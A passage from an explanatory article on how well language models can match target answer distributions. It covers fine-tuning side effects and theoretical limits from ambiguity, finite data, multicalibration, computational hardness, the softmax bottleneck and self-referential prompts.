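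Jo's game-show model had similar trouble with longer replies. It cut off about a third of its stories early. Its jokes were more varied than the original model's, which were nearly all of one type, but it often gave only the setup, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?", and left out the punchline. The model probably learned to stop too soon because its training answers were only a few words long and ended with a stop marker.

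The model trained on opinion questions wrote normally, but became less accurate and less confident on most topics in a multiple-choice general knowledge test. The game-show model became more accurate and more confident on the same test. Jo suspects that practice spreading probability over the letters A to D carried over to questions with one right answer.

The 2024 study found little change in writing and reasoning after its training, which also used short answers. Since the side effects vary this much, developers need to test each model on ordinary tasks as well as on sampling. Mixing full-length replies and worked solutions into the training data might prevent some of the damage, because the model would also practice tasks that call for reasoning first or a longer answer.

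## Whether any fix can hold for every prompt

Every remedy so far has worked on some prompts and failed on others. Calibration Fine-Tuning carried over to new kinds of distribution, for example, but left Wednesday far too common among random days of the week. Whether a better method could work for every prompt depends on what "work" means. Developers could aim for any of three things:

- **A match on average.** The error is small when averaged over the prompts that people send.
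- **A match for groups.** The answers have the right proportions within each of many named groups of prompts, such as medical questions or prompts that describe older women.
- **A match on every prompt.** The model's distribution equals the target for each possible prompt, including those nobody has written yet.

If the average total variation distance is 0.02, at most one prompt in ten can have a distance of 0.20 or more. But a prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic could be completely wrong and barely change the average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25.

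Matching only the overall proportions is weaker still, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the earlier example of two political parties.

Some arguments against a match on every prompt show that no output could match the target, while others show only that nobody can compute the right output quickly or confirm it from data.

### When the prompt leaves something out

Philosophers debating GPT-3 described two limits on prompting. The regularity limit is that a model can give the right distribution of answers only if those answers follow patterns in its training text. No prompt could get a model trained in 2020 to report on the 2022 Winter Olympics. Nor could any prompt get GPT-3 to answer "as itself", because its training text contained nothing about GPT-3. The priming limit is that the prompt must also make clear which question and task are intended.

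Both examples depend on one model's training data. A later model can be trained on data about the Olympics, and a search tool can put the results in the prompt.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a limit that more training cannot remove. They treat the prompt as a message about a task that only the user knows. Suppose the user has one of *K* equally likely tasks in mind. For any two of these tasks, every possible output distribution has an average KL divergence of at least δ from the two ideal ones. If the model's internal version of the prompt carries at most *B* bits of information about the task, the expected divergence from what the user wanted is at least

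δ × (1 − (*B* + 1) / log₂ *K*)

whenever this number is positive. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify the task from *B* bits. With 1,024 tasks, identifying one takes 10 bits. If only 5 get through, any guess at the task is wrong at least 1 − 6/10 = 40% of the time. Whenever the output fits another task at least as well as the user's, the divergence from the user's ideal is at least δ, so the expected divergence is at least 0.4δ.

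The main example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The true severity can be any number from 0 to 1, and each point on the scale covers a range of 0.1. The right treatment intensity follows a bell curve centered on the true severity, with standard deviation σ. A model that sees only the score does best by centering its own curve on the middle of that score's range. If the model's curve has the same width as the true one, the expected KL divergence is 0.1²/(24σ²), which is about 0.042 when σ = 0.1. Letting the model widen its curve lowers this only to about 0.040, but a hundred-point scale would cut it to roughly a hundredth. The minimum divergence therefore depends on how precisely the patient can report severity, and a better model would not lower it.

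### One question about three Bernoullis

The same reasoning applies to "When was Bernoulli born?", since several members of the Bernoulli family were famous mathematicians. Suppose a third of askers mean Jacob (born in 1655), a third Johann (1667) and a third Daniel (1700). Each asker's target puts 100% on one year, but the model sees the same words every time. If it gives the three years probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, its expected KL divergence from what the asker meant is

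−(log₂ *q*₁ + log₂ *q*₂ + log₂ *q*₃) / 3

By Gibbs' inequality, this is lowest when each probability is one third, where it equals log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits (1.10 with the natural logarithms used for earlier figures). The general lower bound from Mguni and colleagues is only 0.37 bits here, so it can be far below the true minimum. The average total variation distance is two thirds however the model divides its probability among the three years, even if it always answers 1700.

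The result changes if the target is the mixture of what all the askers want, which is one third for each year. The output that left 1.58 bits of divergence now matches exactly. In general, if *p*ᵢ is what asker *i* wants, *m* is the average over askers and *q* is the model's output,

average of KL(*p*ᵢ, *q*) = average of KL(*p*ᵢ, *m*) + KL(*m*, *q*)

The first term on the right measures how much the askers differ and doesn't depend on the model. The second term is zero when the model outputs the mixture. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't prevent the model from matching the mixture. Even a model trained on individual askers' targets would minimize its expected log loss by outputting the mixture.

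The mixture is the right target for simulating the population of askers. But someone who wants Daniel's birth year gains little from a random draw that is wrong two times out of three. A reply that lists all three years, like those Saparina and Lapata trained their model to write, would help them more.

### When developers restrict the answers

Developers' rules can prevent a model from giving the right distribution even when it interprets the task perfectly. Mguni and colleagues describe a system that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care but may not report a probability above a set cap. If the right probability is 60% and the cap is 30%, the closest permitted output is 30%, which leaves a total variation distance of 0.30 and a KL divergence of 0.19. If a tenth of all cases are like this, the average KL divergence over all cases is at least 0.019.

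Filtering opinions has the same effect. Removing "flat" from the simulated answers about the Earth's shape left a total variation distance of 0.10 from the population. The KL divergence is infinite because the filtered answers exclude one that some people give. Developers can remove this kind of limit by changing the rule, although they may have good reasons to keep it.

Mguni and colleagues prove that any system with limited capacity will fail on some families of tasks, but they do not conclude that prompting fails on all tasks. They suggest that images, memory and interaction could reduce the problem by giving the model more information.

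### What data can guarantee about an unseen prompt

Even if every prompt were clear and had a definite target, a developer would still have to learn the target from examples, and most possible prompts would never appear among them.

In two hypothetical worlds, every prompt is a yes-or-no question. In the first, each prompt has a 50% chance of "yes" every time someone answers it. In the second, a coin toss has fixed each prompt's answer forever, so the chance of "yes" is either 0% or 100%. If the developer sees each prompt only once, the data look exactly the same in both worlds, about half "yes" and half "no" with no pattern, so the developer can't tell which world is real from any amount of such data.

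*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a theorem about this difficulty. The theorem applies to methods that use examples to give an interval for the probability of "yes" on a new input. Whatever the true distribution is, the interval must contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over new inputs. If no input ever repeats and the true probability is always 50%, the intervals must have an average width of at least 0.90, out of a possible 1, however many examples the method receives. Requiring the guarantee to hold separately at each input would be stricter.

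Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so they can repeat, and repeats can distinguish random answers from answers fixed in advance for each prompt. If the same prompt gets "yes" once and "no" once, its answer was not fixed. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows how much repetition a method needs. Let *n* be the number of examples and *M* the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. The intervals can become narrow if *M* is much smaller than *n*², with a width roughly proportional to *M*^(1/4) / *n*^(1/2), but not if *M* is much larger than *n*².

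A million examples spread evenly over a trillion prompts would contain, on average, only 0.5 pairs that share a prompt. Over a hundred million prompts, they would contain about 5,000 such pairs. Narrow intervals are possible in the second case even though the developer has never seen 99% of the prompts, but the guarantee still holds only on average over prompts. Lee and Barber also note that far fewer inputs may matter in practice than are possible. People often send the same questions, so *M* for real traffic is well below the number of strings a model could accept.

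These theorems limit what a developer can guarantee without assumptions, but they don't show that a model will be wrong on a new prompt. If similar prompts have similar answers, a model can learn about one from another, and the fine-tuned models in the previous section did improve on families of distributions they had not been trained on. But this assumption can fail. For example, with the words "ARC Technical Report" in the prompt, GPT-3.5 went from denying that a full solution exists to promising one. A developer who relies on the assumption should test the model on new prompts of the kind they care about.

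### Guarantees for many groups

When a model predicts a number, such as a change in blood pressure, a guarantee that holds on average is easy to get. A developer fits any model to half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and makes the predicted range wide enough to cover 95% of those errors. The error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of errors, so the range will contain about 95% of new outcomes.

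Barber and colleagues consider a developer who wants 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, including groups nobody has named. The developer could demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. But the ranges would usually be much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs never repeat, no method can do much better without assumptions.

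The problem is manageable if the guarantee has to hold only for a limited list of groups. The method computes the range that each listed group needs and gives each person the widest range required by any of their groups. This helps only if the groups are simple enough. If they can divide almost any set of 2*n* + 2 points in every possible way, where *n* is the number of examples, the method again cannot beat the 99.5% solution. Recent work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), takes the impossibility result as given and studies guarantees that are stronger than one on average but weaker than one for each individual.

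*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a guarantee for probabilities called multicalibration. A developer chooses groups of cases, which may overlap. Within each group, the outcome must occur in about 70% of the cases where the model predicts 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration over whole sets of questions, whereas multicalibration also requires it within each chosen group.

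A developer can achieve it by correcting errors repeatedly. The developer looks for a group and a prediction level where the average prediction is wrong, shifts those predictions by the size of the error, and searches again. Shifting a share *s* of all predictions by an error *g* lowers the mean squared error by *s* × *g*². If each correction affects at least 5% of the predictions and removes an error of at least 10 percentage points, it lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0005. The mean squared error starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below 0, so the process ends within 2,000 corrections. The developer needs enough real answers in each group to measure the errors.

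A hypothetical survey shows how this can still fail on an individual prompt. The table gives the share of people who answer "yes". The four kinds of people are equally common.

| | City | Countryside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Older | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated for younger people, older people, city dwellers and country dwellers, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points for every combination of age and location in the table. Adding "younger people in cities" to the list of groups would expose the error, but the model could still make a similar error within that group if its members differ in another trait. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) uses the term "algorithmic stereotyping" for cases where a model makes similar predictions for all members of a diverse group.

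Questions with more possible answers require more data. If a developer rounds probabilities to the nearest 10%, a yes-or-no question has 11 possible predictions, but a question with four answers has 286, and each group needs enough data to check all those that the model uses. The developer also needs an algorithm that can find the groups where the model errs, which is a hard learning problem when the groups are complicated. Membership in a group can be partial, however. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) uses degrees of membership, which would suit a prompt that is partly about medicine and partly about law.

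### When the right distribution is too hard to compute

Computing the right probabilities may take too long, even when the prompt is clear and the target distribution is fully known. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this for text made up of a logic formula followed by one of its solutions, chosen at random.

In the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", each letter is true or false. Of the 16 combinations, 11 make the formula true, and A is true in 8 of those 11. If the model writes one of these solutions as four digits, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the first digit should be 1 with a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. Checking one solution is easy, but getting the first digit's probability right requires information about all of them. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

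Clever methods avoid trying every combination for many formulas, but probably not for all. Any formula *F* can be turned into a new one with an extra variable X at the front. The new formula is true when X and all the other variables are false, or when X and *F* are both true. It always has at least one solution, and it has a solution with X true exactly when *F* has a solution. If a model gave the right probability for the first digit, we could therefore tell whether *F* has a solution. A probability correct to within a constant factor would be enough, because we only need to know whether the probability that X is true is zero. Lin and colleagues also prove a version in which all the probabilities are above zero.

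SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution. The proof assumes that no program can solve it for every formula if the program's running time and stored data both grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, but nobody has proved it, and it is stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP. The stored data stand for a model's parameters and can contain anything, so the result holds however the model is trained. A table with an answer for every formula would get around the result, but its size would grow exponentially with the formula's length.

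*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result, assuming only that P ≠ NP. For some efficient model and some easily checked rule, no efficient model of the usual kind can produce all of the first model's outputs that obey the rule and no others.

The order of the text matters too. In Yudkowsky's example, a writer multiplies two primes and puts the product before them, so a model that works from left to right has to factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if factoring is hard, the total variation distance between the model's documents and the real ones is at least 0.99 once the numbers are long enough.

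Ordinary requests can run into a milder form of this problem when they place a requirement on the whole text, such as a rhyme, a meter or a fixed ending. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing exactly how a model's probabilities should change to meet such requirements is, in general, at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula.

Suppose a model starts a line of verse with "red" or "blue" equally often. Without intervention, it ends the line with the required rhyme 10% of the time after "red" and 90% after "blue". Among the lines that rhyme, 10% should then start with "red". If the software lets the model write freely and then forces the last word, 50% will start with "red", which is a total variation distance of 0.40 from the correct proportions. Discarding every line that doesn't rhyme and starting again gives the right proportions,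 but if only one line in a million meets the requirement, it takes a million attempts on average.

### Whether longer reasoning escapes the limit

Models can now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which gives them far more computation than a single pass through the network. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text written before the visible text adds power. A model could choose a solution in the hidden text and then write a formula to fit it, as the writer in Yudkowsky's example chooses the primes first.

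This doesn't help when the user has already supplied the formula. If the length of the reasoning grows only polynomially, the total computation does too, and the same assumption rules out success on every formula. Reasoning can avoid this limit only if its length may grow faster than any polynomial. Checking every combination of values for 100 variables, at a trillion per second, would take about 40 billion years. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) likewise notes that reasoning steps expand what these models can do, but that some next tokens remain too hard to compute.

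The result concerns worst-case formulas. Lin and colleagues leave open how common such hard distributions are, and a question about reading habits or a request for a coin toss does not contain a hard logic problem. The theorem therefore rules out a fix that works for every prompt, but it gives little reason to expect a fix to fail on survey questions.

### The softmax bottleneck

A separate limit comes from the last layer of the network. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each token by multiplying this vector with a fixed vector for that token. If the hidden vector has at least two fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, the network cannot produce some combinations of next-token distributions across prompts. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

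Suppose a model has one dimension and three tokens, A, B and C. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the hidden number times the difference between the tokens' fixed numbers. If the true probabilities of A, B and C for one prompt are in the ratio 4:2:1, their fixed numbers must be distinct and equally spaced. If the ratio for another prompt is 2:1:1, B and C must have the same fixed number. No choice of fixed numbers meets both requirements.

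Large models have thousands of dimensions, and three independent directions are enough to produce any relative proportions among four one-token answers, as long as none is exactly zero. Reasoning loosens the limit further, because an answer's probability is then an average over many chains of reasoning, and averaging can produce distributions that a single softmax cannot. The bottleneck matters more when a model must produce precise probabilities for thousands of tokens at once.

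### A prompt about the model's own probability

The limits so far come from missing information, too little data, too little computation or the design of the network. An elementary construction defeats even a model with none of these problems. Consider this prompt:

"Answer A if your probability of answering A is under one half, otherwise B."

Let *a* be the probability that the model answers A to this prompt. If *a* is below one half, the target is 100% A, and the total variation distance is 1 − *a*, which is more than one half. If *a* is one half or more, the target is 100% B, and the distance is *a*, which is at least one half.

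| Model's probability of A | Target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always A | 0.90 |
| 49% | Always A | 0.51 |
| 50% | Always B | 0.50 |
| 90% | Always B | 0.90 |

The distance is therefore at least 0.50 whatever the model does. Knowing its own probability exactly would not help, since every value is wrong.

The argument works only because the target changes suddenly at one half. The instruction "Answer A with a probability of one minus your probability of answering A" also refers to the model, but a model can satisfy it by answering A half the time. If a rule's target changes continuously with the model's probability, at least one probability satisfies the rule. In the server test described earlier, the attacker also reacted to the model's habits, but choosing evenly was still the best policy.

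One reply is that a target should not depend on the model being tested. If we accept only targets fixed in advance, this argument no longer applies, and an enormous lookup table could in principle match them all for prompts up to a given length. Another reply is to add a separate program that reads the model's probability and prints the correct letter. That works if "your" in the prompt refers only to the model inside, but fails if it refers to the combined system. A sensible assistant would explain that the request has no consistent answer, which would be more helpful than either letter but would not match the target.

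Few users will ever send such a prompt, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every prompt.

### Adding context and asking questions

For everyday prompts, missing information is probably the most common of these obstacles and often the easiest to remove. If a user asks for the birth date of the Bernoulli who wrote *Hydrodynamica*, they can only mean Daniel, so the floor falls from 1.58 bits to zero.

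The model can also ask a clarifying question. If it asks "Do you mean Daniel?", a third of users say yes, which leaves no uncertainty. The other two thirds say no, which leaves two equally likely people, or 1 bit. The average floor therefore falls to 0.67 bits. Asking "Which Bernoulli do you mean?" could remove it completely. But asking takes the user's time and works only if the user knows the answer. A researcher who runs thousands of simulated interviews has to settle such questions in the prompt beforehand.

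Adding context also makes a model's answers harder to check, because there is less data for more specific prompts. Ten facts about a person, with four possible values each, make about a million different descriptions, and a survey of 2,000 people can cover at most 0.2% of them. The same survey has an average of 500 people in each of the 40 groups defined by one fact and 125 in each of the 720 groups defined by two, so a developer could check the model's answers for both kinds of group, though more roughly for the second.
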